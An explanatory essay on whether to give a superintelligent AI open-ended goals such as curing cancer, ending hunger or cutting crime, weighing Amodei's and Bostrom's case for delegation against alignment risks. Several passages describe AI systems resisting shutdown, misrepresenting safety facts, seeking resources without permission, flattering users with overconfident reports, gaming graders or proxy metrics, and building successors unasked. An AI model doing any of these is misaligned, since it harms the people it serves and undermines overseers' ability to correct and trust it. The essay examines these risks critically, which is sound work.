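# Asking a superintelligent AI to cure disease, cut crime and end hunger: the case for and against open-ended goals

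## What it means to give an AI system an open-ended goal

An open-ended goal has no fixed method, limit or stopping point. Examples include "cure cancer", "reduce crime", "end hunger" and "keep humans safe". People regularly give such goals to governments and charities, whose staff fill in the details, argue over them and sometimes refuse. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether anyone should give open-ended goals to an AI system far more capable than its users. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary. The question has become more practical since companies began selling AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

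Three systems could respond very differently to the request "cure cancer". A search tool returns pages about tumours and treatments, and the user reads them and decides what to do. A research agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps on a computer, might spend several days reading a few thousand papers, writing code and analysing a public set of tumour genomes to produce a shortlist of drug targets. It makes hundreds of small choices that nobody reviews at the time, but its operator sets its tools and budget and reads the result before any patient is treated. A superintelligence free to choose its own means could design drugs and run the laboratories that test them. It could also raise money, hire staff, lobby regulators or buy computing power, since all of these would help and the user ruled none of them out.

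### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. In the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires it to perform far better than any expert wherever that is possible, which excludes tasks such as noughts and crosses. He adds that it need not be the most powerful system anyone could build. Present systems fall short of superintelligence. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee.

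An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what the people it serves intend. The match can be partial. For example, a research agent may look hard for good drug targets but overstate its confidence because its users like confident reports. Carlsmith lists worse behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, misrepresenting facts that bear on safety and seeking resources without permission. He says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it does such things and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. Alignment is separate from ability and is not part of the definition of superintelligence.

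Delegation means letting a system choose and carry out actions without approving each one, and it comes in degrees. The user of the search tool delegates almost nothing, the operator of the research agent delegates a few days of desk work, and whoever instructs the superintelligence delegates nearly everything.

The opposite of an open-ended goal is a bounded task, which has a stated scope, set means and a clear end, such as "Rank these 500 compounds by expected toxicity." A chemist can see when the ranking is complete and can test the top ten in a laboratory. "Cure cancer" is open-ended. Cancer is a large family of diseases, and somebody has to decide which to tackle first, whether prevention counts, what risks volunteers may be exposed to and how much to spend. A person settles most such questions before a bounded task starts, whereas a system given an open-ended goal settles them as it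 works. Much of the disagreement over open-ended goals is about whether people can accept how the system does this.

Most measurements of AI ability use bounded tasks. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that the usual tests are well-defined, self-contained jobs with easily checked answers. In a real workplace, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the aim shifts as people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has admitted that automatic scoring makes the tasks in its own best-known test less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). In November 2026 METR reported on a less well-defined task, in which AI models had to design new tests of AI ability for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom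 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers judged none of the designs useful, although newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year.

A proxy objective is the measurable target that a system pursues in place of what people want. A well-known example from cancer medicine is the five-year survival rate. Suppose a patient will die at 70 whatever doctors do. The patient counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find the tumour at 64, but not if they find it at 67. A system told to raise the survival rate could therefore succeed through earlier diagnosis alone, without extending anyone's life. Something similar may already happen in commercial products. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is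 very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, not a controlled test.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter by Bostrom, explains how he sorts advanced AI systems by what they do with a request. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue aims that may take years. Bostrom also discusses tools, which are programs that do not act as agents with goals. Ordinary systems can fit these types. A participant in the guide's discussion proposed search engines as present-day oracles, industrial robots as genies, and self-driving cars and automated trading systems as sovereigns. Grace says that an AI system with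 an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign if it worked without direction.

A person with any of the four concerns can put it to an AI system in each of these forms:

| Concern | Question for an oracle | Command for a genie | Standing goal for a sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Which proteins look like the best drug targets in this tumour? | Design a drug against this protein and report back | Cure cancer |
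| Crime | Which of these lighting plans would prevent the most burglaries? | Draw up next month's patrol schedule | Reduce crime |
| Hunger | Where are harvests likely to fail next year? | Get this shipment of grain to these three towns | End hunger |
| Safety | Which bridges in the county are closest to failure? | Inspect and repair this bridge | Keep humans safe |

The short slogans all belong in the right-hand column, though some fit there more clearly than others. "Cure cancer" comes closest to a genie's command, because one can at least imagine finishing the job. But the work would take years and many thousands of decisions, and a genie that decides that much between commands is hard to tell from a sovereign. Bostrom himself regards the line between the two as a fine one. "End hunger" describes a condition that somebody has to maintain, since people need to eat every day. "Reduce crime"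 has no obvious stopping point short of zero crime. "Keep humans safe" never finishes, and a system that took it literally would have a reason to stay in charge for as long as there were humans.

Building only oracles would not eliminate the risk of misaligned goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that answering hard questions is already goal-directed work, because the system has to decide what to study, which lines of thought to pursue and which of countless possible answers to give. He thought people imagine that a machine could answer without wanting anything because answering feels effortless to them, as when someone glances at a watch and says "half past seven". His argument does not show that an oracle is as dangerous as a genie, which has more ways to act on misaligned goals. Bostrom points out that anyone who plans to lock a genie away under heavy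 guard might do better to give it less access in the first place and ask it for blueprints.

Still, the types are hard to rank by safety. Each can more or less imitate the others, and an oracle that can explain how to cure cancer could probably explain how to build a genie. Even an oracle that works perfectly can serve a malicious owner. Bostrom gives dependence on a single human as one reason he thinks the order of safety is less obvious than it looks.

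Genies and sovereigns might also come with a preview of what the system is about to do. Grace doubts that this would help much where it matters most. A system with an inaccurate model of what people value can't identify which details of a long plan would appal them, so it may leave those details out of a summary short enough for a person to read.

### Three separate questions

Debates about these goals tend to run together three questions that can have different answers:

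1. Could such a system solve the problem?
2. Is it wise to state the problem to it as a goal?
3. May it build a more capable system to do the job?

A system would need more than intelligence to solve the problem. Carlsmith notes that experiments and new infrastructure take time, however intelligent the planner is. A system might design a good cancer drug in an afternoon and still have to wait years to learn what it does to patients. Carlsmith also notes that the benefits of AI depend partly on whether people permit them, just as building rules can block housing construction.

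Whether an AI system can achieve an open-ended goal is a separate question from whether to give it that goal. A hospital could own a system capable of ending cancer and ask it only bounded questions. Carlsmith counts people as having access to the benefits of superintelligence once they could safely use it for such ends, whether or not they choose to. Someone who thinks the hospital is too cautious must argue that the delay from asking only bounded questions would cause many deaths. Someone who approves must argue that it would not, or that the alternative is worse.

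A user who gives an AI system an open-ended goal can easily permit it to build a more capable successor without noticing. A better researcher would be a great help in curing cancer, for example, so a user who asks for a cure and sets no limit on means has in effect allowed the system to build one. The incentive to do so is strongest when the present system is not good enough to do the job itself.

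That is the position in late 2026, although the length of task that agents can complete unaided has grown quickly. METR measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. By this measure, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, managed about 12 hours, though Lee gives the margin of error as 5 to 66 hours. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing a report in *The Information*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week. Figures from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents alone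 completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and estimates a task length of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes for Google. The choice of success rate matters a good deal for delegation, because a person who cannot rely on the result has to check it.

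### The main views and who holds them

The case for delegation rests on the size of the benefits. In the best-known forecast of them, the essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years. But in 2026 he called on the industry to pace its development of AI.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the classic case against giving an AI system an open-ended goal. They argue that people are likely to leave something important out of any goal they write down, and that a sufficiently capable system would pursue the goal at the expense of whatever they left out.

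The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, among others, reply that this fear misjudges modern systems. They argue that these systems pick up what people mean as well as what they say, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and feedback. Naam instead doubts the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Someone can share that doubt and still think a superintelligence would be dangerous if it came.

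In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz opposes "handoverism", his word for giving the future over to AI, even assuming the AI is aligned. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AI systems as a loss of control, so people could avoid every disaster on his list and still end up with little say over their own lives.

Carlsmith makes the clearest case for delegation within limits. He wants people to keep open other ways of getting the benefits, such as systems with narrow abilities or agents that care only about short-term results. He would accept delay, or the loss of some benefits, if safety required it.

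Writers divide differently over AI successors, because some of the most cautious see a use for them. Carlsmith counts safe help with designing the next generation of AI among the most valuable things a superintelligence could offer, and he includes the possibility that it might tell people it could not make that generation safe. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, raises the opposing worry that each system brings the next one sooner, leaving people less time to check each one before it starts work on its own replacement.

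## The case for delegation: curing disease

Supporters of delegating medical research to a very capable AI system argue that disease kills tens of millions of people a year, that far more intelligence would prevent many of these deaths sooner, and that more people will therefore die if the system is held back. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the fullest defence of the claim about intelligence. Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran an AI company, calls his forecasts educated guesses. The essay also covers poverty, mental health and government, but he sees the clearest gains in biology. He describes a world in which everything goes right, so he assumes that the AI is aligned.

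### What more intelligence can speed up

The forecast starts from what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including browsing the internet, ordering materials and giving people directions. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This may fall short of superintelligence, since his definition requires each copy to be better than the best humans, but not far better.

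To estimate what these geniuses would achieve, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is what one more worker adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can hold a project back however clever the people or machines working on it are:

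- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can today.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone may do. Amodei's examples include the legal requirements on clinical trials.
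- Physical laws set limits on things such as the speed of travel and the energy that computers need.

The first four can loosen with time. For instance, an AI system might invent a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on live animals. Amodei also suggests that AI could, within ethical limits, help create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. That would be political work, which might surprise someone who asked for a cancer cure.

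### From ten years to a century

Amodei argues that AI could do more for biology than analyse data. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, invents measuring techniques and tells people in the laboratory what to do, much as a professor directs graduate students. He is replying to the many biologists who doubt that AI can transform their field, because a program that analyses data can't fix bad data.

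His estimate of the speed-up rests on a small number of discoveries. He thinks biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or altering them precisely, and that these arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of the body and reprogram them to attack a disease. Amodei believes that a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

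- A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than a long random search.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money was probably not the main constraint.
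- Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue them at the same time.

At ten times the present rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. More copies of the AI can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten an experiment that takes six months, and some questions need several experiments, one after another.

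Amodei argues that clinical trials can fit into this schedule because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. When a drug works very well, a smaller study can show it. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He allows about a year per drug, with a few attempts at each.

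The tenfold figure holds only if the rest of biology speeds up as much as the major discoveries do. If those discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at today's rate, ten times as many discoveries would give 5.5 times as much progress, or roughly 28 to 55 years' worth in five to ten years. If each discovery also has to wait for work that nobody can speed up, and that work takes up half the time now, the overall speed-up is only about 1.8 times. Amodei avoids these lower figures by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the discoveries. He gives much less evidence for this than for the claim that cleverer people would make more discoveries.

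In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the biology writer Niko McCarty largely accepts Amodei's list of obstacles but thinks people must remove some of them before a superintelligence could be fully useful. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. Hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes have unknown functions, although it is the most studied microbe. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take a week. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. The cause was a chemical leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find it, a robot would have needed to notice the oily film on the dish.

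Amodei could answer that a virtual biologist would invent better instruments and soon learn to look for oily films. McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology. They disagree mostly about what comes first, which affects how much anyone gains by delegating early. If biology mainly lacks good measurements, cheaper DNA and faster experiments would help now, and people can work on both without a superintelligence.

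Some readers find the forecast too modest. One commenter on Amodei's essay complains that he gives no reason why AI would stop improving once it is slightly better than the best humans. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the other limits will reduce the effect on science. Another commenter doubts that anyone can be confident those limits would hold against more intellectual work than civilisation has ever spent on any subject. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has observed research done by a million geniuses working together.

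### The price of a year's delay

If the forecast is even partly right, waiting means that people will die of diseases AI could have cured. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) summarizes AI executives' argument that anyone who slows down a system that can cure cancer is in effect letting people die. Its guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, thinks the promise is false and serves to justify a dangerous race. But it is worth doing a calculation before dismissing the argument.

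The computer scientist Stuart Russell says one person dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, which works out to about nine million deaths a year, or nearly 25,000 a day. If a superintelligence could find a complete cure, a year's delay in finding it would mean about nine million more deaths. Slow trials do not reduce this number, because even if a cure takes eight years to get from the computer to the patient, starting a year late still means it arrives a year late.

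Now suppose that starting a year earlier adds some risk that the system kills everyone. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so an added risk of 0.11% means nine million expected deaths, which cancels the gain. The answer changes with what one counts:

| What a year's delay costs | Amount lost | Added risk of human extinction that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 9 million lives | 0.11%, or about 1 in 900 |
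| Cancer deaths, if each patient would have gained 15 years | 135 million years of life | 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,400 |
| Deaths from all causes | 62 million lives | 0.76%, or about 1 in 130 |

The middle row assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. All three rows ignore future generations, and counting their loss would make the tolerable risk much smaller. The calculation also assumes that delaying the AI by a year delays the cure by a year. If McCarty is right about the bottleneck, laboratories could spend that year collecting measurements the AI would need anyway, and the delay would do less harm than calculated.

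Permanently refusing to ask an AI to cure disease would lead to far more deaths than waiting a year. One participant in a discussion of *The costs of caution* imagines that a highly capable AI arrives in 2035 and brings the cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040, allowing time for human trials. At nine million deaths a year, more than 1.4 billion people would die of cancer in those 160 years without the AI.

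### Bostrom's case for surgery

Bostrom, who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has since made the most elaborate version of this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without it. The paper rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure ageing as well as particular diseases.

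His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

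(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The limit is also lower for a person who cares less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's medium setting, it falls to about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models allow for such caution.

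Bostrom uses those models to estimate the best time to launch. A delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die waiting. For most combinations of risk and safety progress, he finds that the best delay is no more than a few years. A longer wait is unnecessary if safety research moves very fast, and adds too little safety if it moves very slowly. He often favors moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing for some months or a few years, because researchers learn most once they can test the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

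The model's estimate of the harm from a short pause is probably too high. It assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, which means that one person in 40 dies each year. At that rate, and without discounting, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts a 20% risk of catastrophe to about 18%. But the actual death rate, 170,000 people a day, is closer to one person in 130 each year, because most people alive are not old. At that rate, a cut from 20% to about 19.4% would be enough. Anyone who expects a year of safety research to remove even a thirtieth of the risk therefore has a reason to wait, on Bostrom's own values.

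Bostrom's values are a bigger source of disagreement. He counts only the interests of people now alive. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors, and said that he had set aside how to minimise the risk of extinction. A critic in the online discussion predicted that people would use the calculation to make acceleration sound desirable, although it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that complicated ethical questions may need analysing one part at a time. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

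The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everybody, while a heart patient chooses only for himself. Bostrom recognises that interests conflict, since the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity more easily than its author had expected, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. The people who decide may therefore choose a higher risk than the public would.

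### Why supporters want an open-ended goal

None of this shows that anyone should tell an AI system to "cure cancer" instead of giving it one bounded task at a time. But nobody knows the steps to an undiscovered cure, so nobody can write the list of tasks.

CRISPR came out of research on how bacteria fight off viruses, which a manager who wanted better treatments for inherited disease in 1990 would hardly have commissioned. If Amodei is right that the best projects often looked unpromising at first, people who break the work into sensible tasks will tend to leave out the most important ones. Supervision also slows the work. A system that works at 50 times human speed but stops each evening for a committee to approve its next experiment will spend most of its time waiting.

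This is a good argument for letting the system choose what to investigate, but a much weaker one for letting it use any means. A university lets a professor choose research questions freely, while an ethics board controls what the professor may do to patients. Finding a cure for cancer may require a strange hypothesis about bacteria, but it doesn't obviously require the power to lobby parliament or move money between banks. Russell's warning is about means. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell imagines a machine giving the whole population tumours to speed up its trials.

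Amodei would say that an aligned system would not do this, since it would not want to break laws or harm people. His case for delegation therefore covers only systems that are already aligned. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls misalignment a real risk that is not trivial to address, though he denies that it is inevitable or even probable from first principles.

### Whether AI is likelier to save humanity than to destroy it

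Some supporters think the calculations above wrongly count the danger of catastrophe against AI, when AI could reduce it. A writer in the magazine Persuasion, answering a call for a treaty to ban superintelligence, argues that the usual warnings become much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help to develop a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one. The writer says AI might also reduce the threats of asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation. A ban would give up this protection, and some of the threats would remain even without advanced AI. Bostrom makes a similar point about war and new bioweapons, but he assumes that the superintelligence is aligned.

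The argument is right that a world without superintelligence is not safe. But listing good uses does not show that they are more likely than bad ones. A virus spreads by itself, whereas a vaccine needs factories, trials and willing patients, so an attacker might still have the advantage even if both were designed with equal skill. The *Persuasion* writer also doubts that AI will improve itself without limit or form goals of its own. Someone who shares those doubts can reasonably want more AI in medicine, but has less reason to expect the vast benefits that Bostrom weighs against the risk, because those come from the kind of superintelligence the writer finds implausible.

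### What AI has done for patients so far

The best-known achievement is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human work on a biological problem, but he notes that it is a narrow tool, and it was not given an open-ended goal.

Drugs that AI helped to discover have reached human trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of these molecules succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate, though only about ten molecules had got that far. These results suggest that AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at working out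 which part of a disease to attack. One would expect this from McCarty's account of how little biologists understand about cells.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the more encouraging cases. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. It tested the drug on 71 patients in a phase 2a trial and published the results in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. However, each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

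In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the *New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the episode is weak evidence that AI can work as a virtual biologist, because people had already done much of the slow work. Even on Anthropic's account, turning an enzyme system into a treatment would take much more work.

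Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, complained in Townhall in November 2026 that two years after Amodei's essay, Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured. He wants companies to direct more of their computing power to disease, and thinks a cure for cancer before the end of President Trump's term is "very doable". He points out that unreleased AI systems have resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, although OpenAI warns that some of its results could contain errors. He takes these results as a sign that medicine could soon follow. But a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for a cell to divide or a patient to recover, so given Amodei's list of limits, we would expect rapid progress in mathematics even if medicine stayed slow.

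The complaint is fair against anyone who promised cures by now, but Amodei did not. His five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, and he allows about a year for each successful drug even if everything goes well. If such a system appeared in 2027, his forecast period would end between 2032 and 2037. The lack of cures in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence against his forecast, though his supporters can't yet cite any cures as evidence for it. A fairer early test would be whether AI-discovered drugs start to succeed in phase 2 trials more often than other drugs, since a better understanding of disease should first show there.

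## Hunger and crime: goals that people dispute

Ending hunger and cutting crime are harder goals to give an AI system than curing cancer. People who want cancer cured mostly agree on what a cure would be, and a doctor can usually tell whether a patient still has the disease. People disagree more about what success against hunger or crime would look like. Much hunger and crime also comes from what people do to one another, so better science would remove only part of it. Amodei asks how much being smarter would help in medicine, and how soon. The answer is less encouraging for hunger and crime.

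### How many people go hungry, and why

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and four other UN agencies publish the standard count of hungry people. FAO's *SOFI 2026* (2026) puts the number in 2025 at about 645 million, or 7.8% of the world's population. That is nearly 14 million fewer than in 2024 and 43 million fewer than in 2022. UN officials gave a range of 608 to 696 million when they presented the estimate, so the yearly fall is much smaller than the uncertainty about the total. Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026) notes that the number is still 61 million higher than in 2019. About 309 million of the hungry live in Africa, where one person in five is hungry. WHO's *UN report* (2026) projects 510 to 520 million hungry people in 2030. The projection would have been 503 million without this year's conflict in the Middle East, which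 has pushed up energy and fertiliser prices.

These figures count people who regularly get too little energy from their food. Other definitions give very different totals. About 2.1 billion people sometimes had to cut the quality or quantity of what they ate in 2025. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026) counts 266 million people in 47 countries and territories who faced acute hunger, meaning they needed urgent help. "End hunger" could therefore mean helping 266 million people, 645 million or more than two billion. A system that aimed to help only the smallest group might do nothing for a family that eats every day but can afford only rice.

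The same report sorts the countries in crisis by the main cause of acute hunger in each:

| Main cause | Countries and territories | People in acute hunger | What more intelligence could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 19 | 147.4 million | Safer delivery routes, earlier warnings | A ceasefire, or permission to deliver food |
| Extreme weather | 16 | 87.5 million | Hardier crops, better forecasts | Money to act on them |
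| Economic shocks | 12 | 29.8 million | Better economic policy | A government willing to adopt it |

Conflict is the main cause of hunger for 56% of these people. This share is rough because each country is counted under one main cause, even when it has several. Yemen, for example, is counted as an economic crisis, although fighting and airstrikes have restricted the movement of goods and raised transport costs.

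Some hunger has little to do with a lack of knowledge, as events in Gaza in 2025 show. About 641,000 people there faced catastrophic hunger in August and September, after months of intense fighting and tight restrictions on supplies. The fighting then eased, more food got in, and the number fell to a little over 100,000 by October and November. Analysts projected 1,900 for December. This happened without new crops or better ways to transport food. The situation remained fragile because it depended on food continuing to arrive.

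### What a superintelligence could add

Science could do more about hunger caused by extreme weather. In 2025 Syria had one of its worst droughts in over 30 years, and its wheat and barley harvests were 60% below average. Crop varieties that lost half as much would have fed many more people. Amodei expects AI to bring about a second Green Revolution, like the one in the twentieth century, when fertilisers, pesticides and new farming methods greatly raised crop yields. He also expects AI to make food supply chains more efficient.

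The UN Food and Agriculture Organization reports that food production has grown in many regions while nutritious food has stayed expensive, because storage, processing, transport and retail add to its price. Fruit, for example, spoils without reliable electricity to keep it cold. An AI system could design a cheaper refrigerator and plan better delivery routes, but someone would still have to build the roads and power lines.

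Bigger harvests also do not always reach the people who lack food. In Guatemala in 2025, dry weather badly hurt subsistence farmers, and many poor families lost the crop they would have eaten, while larger farms had a fairly normal maize harvest. Better forecasts have a similar limit, because earlier warning of a drought helps little if aid agencies can't pay for grain. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that funding for food crises has fallen back to the level of about a decade ago.

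That makes poverty the larger problem. Amodei has a plan for it, though he is less confident about it than about biology. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He points out that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match that growth, and new technology, including better health care, might add another 10%. Amodei calls the resulting 20% annual growth a "dream scenario" and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years.

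Five years looks far too short for Africa to reach China's current income per person of around $13,000. At 20% growth a year, $2,000 per person would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Africa's population is also growing, so income per person would rise more slowly than the economy as a whole. Even the dream scenario would therefore probably take more than ten years.

Amodei is less confident partly because economies are extremely complex and much of what holds them back is human, including corruption and weak institutions. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy centrally, and thinks governments should not hand over their economic policy even if it could. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that firms such as Walmart already know more about consumers than a decentralised process could, which might weaken the usual case against central planning.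 But Amodei also worries about self-determination. Some governments will not want an AI finance minister and some people will refuse new treatments or technologies, and he does not think it is acceptable to force them.

A superintelligence told to end hunger could offer a clever peace plan to an army that is starving a city, but the commanders may understand the plan and still prefer the siege. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace, since both sides in a conflict can use it. If the plan failed, the system would have to either accept that some people will go hungry or overrule those responsible, perhaps by bribing the commanders, cutting off their fuel or replacing the government. Some people would welcome this, and it might be right in a particular case, but the person who gave the instruction may not have meant to authorise the overthrow of a government.

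Disagreement over hunger extends beyond the worst governments. FAO wants countries to keep food markets open and avoid restricting exports. IPES-Food, an international panel of food experts, lists dependence on imported food among the causes of African hunger, according to Down To Earth. The two positions are partly compatible, but they can give a finance minister reasons for different policies. A ban on grain exports after a bad harvest can keep bread cheap at home and make it more expensive in a poorer country next door. More intelligence could improve the estimates of both effects, but it could not settle how much a foreigner's meal should count against a citizen's.

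### Fewer crimes or fewer records

Better design does reduce some crime. Engine immobilisers made cars harder to steal without requiring surveillance of car thieves. A superintelligence could probably think of many more such designs. To know whether they worked, it would need to measure crime, and the obvious way to do that is unreliable.

Suppose a town has 1,000 offences a year and victims report 40% of them, so the police record 400. If victims then report only 30%, the police record 300, and recorded crime falls by a quarter although there are just as many offences. Victims might report less because, for example, the police closed a local station, treated them rudely or replaced a phone call with a long online form. An AI given the proxy objective of reducing recorded crime would have a reason to do all of these.

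The measure can also make success look like failure. Suppose the police win people's trust, offences fall to 900 and victims now report half of them. The police record 450, and the town appears to have 12.5% more crime than before.

Surveys that ask a sample of households about their experiences, including offences they never reported, avoid much of this problem, but they miss murder, shoplifting and most tax fraud. To combine offences into one total, someone still has to decide how many stolen bicycles are as bad as one stabbing, and whether to count an employer who underpays 200 workers. A legislature can also reduce crime immediately by making something legal, but people who think the activity should be a crime will not regard that as progress.

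Hunger statistics have a similar weakness. The number of people in acute hunger appeared to fall in 2025, but UNHCR explains that this was largely because fewer countries had usable data. Comparable figures were missing for 18 countries and territories. Three of them, Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, together had more than 27 million people in acute hunger the year before. The reported number can therefore fall because data collection has stopped, and aid cuts can cause this without anyone intending to deceive.

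### What predictive policing has achieved

Police forces have already tried to reduce crime through predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where offences will happen or who is likely to be involved in them. These programs are far from superintelligent, but the trials help show how much of the problem better prediction could solve.

The basic idea is sound, because crime is concentrated in a small number of places. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of efforts to reduce crime at particular places, from extra patrols to changes in the surroundings. Most of these efforts reduced crime by a modest to moderate amount, without pushing much of it to nearby areas. Police forces can target such places with an ordinary map, though, so the software has to improve on what analysts already know.

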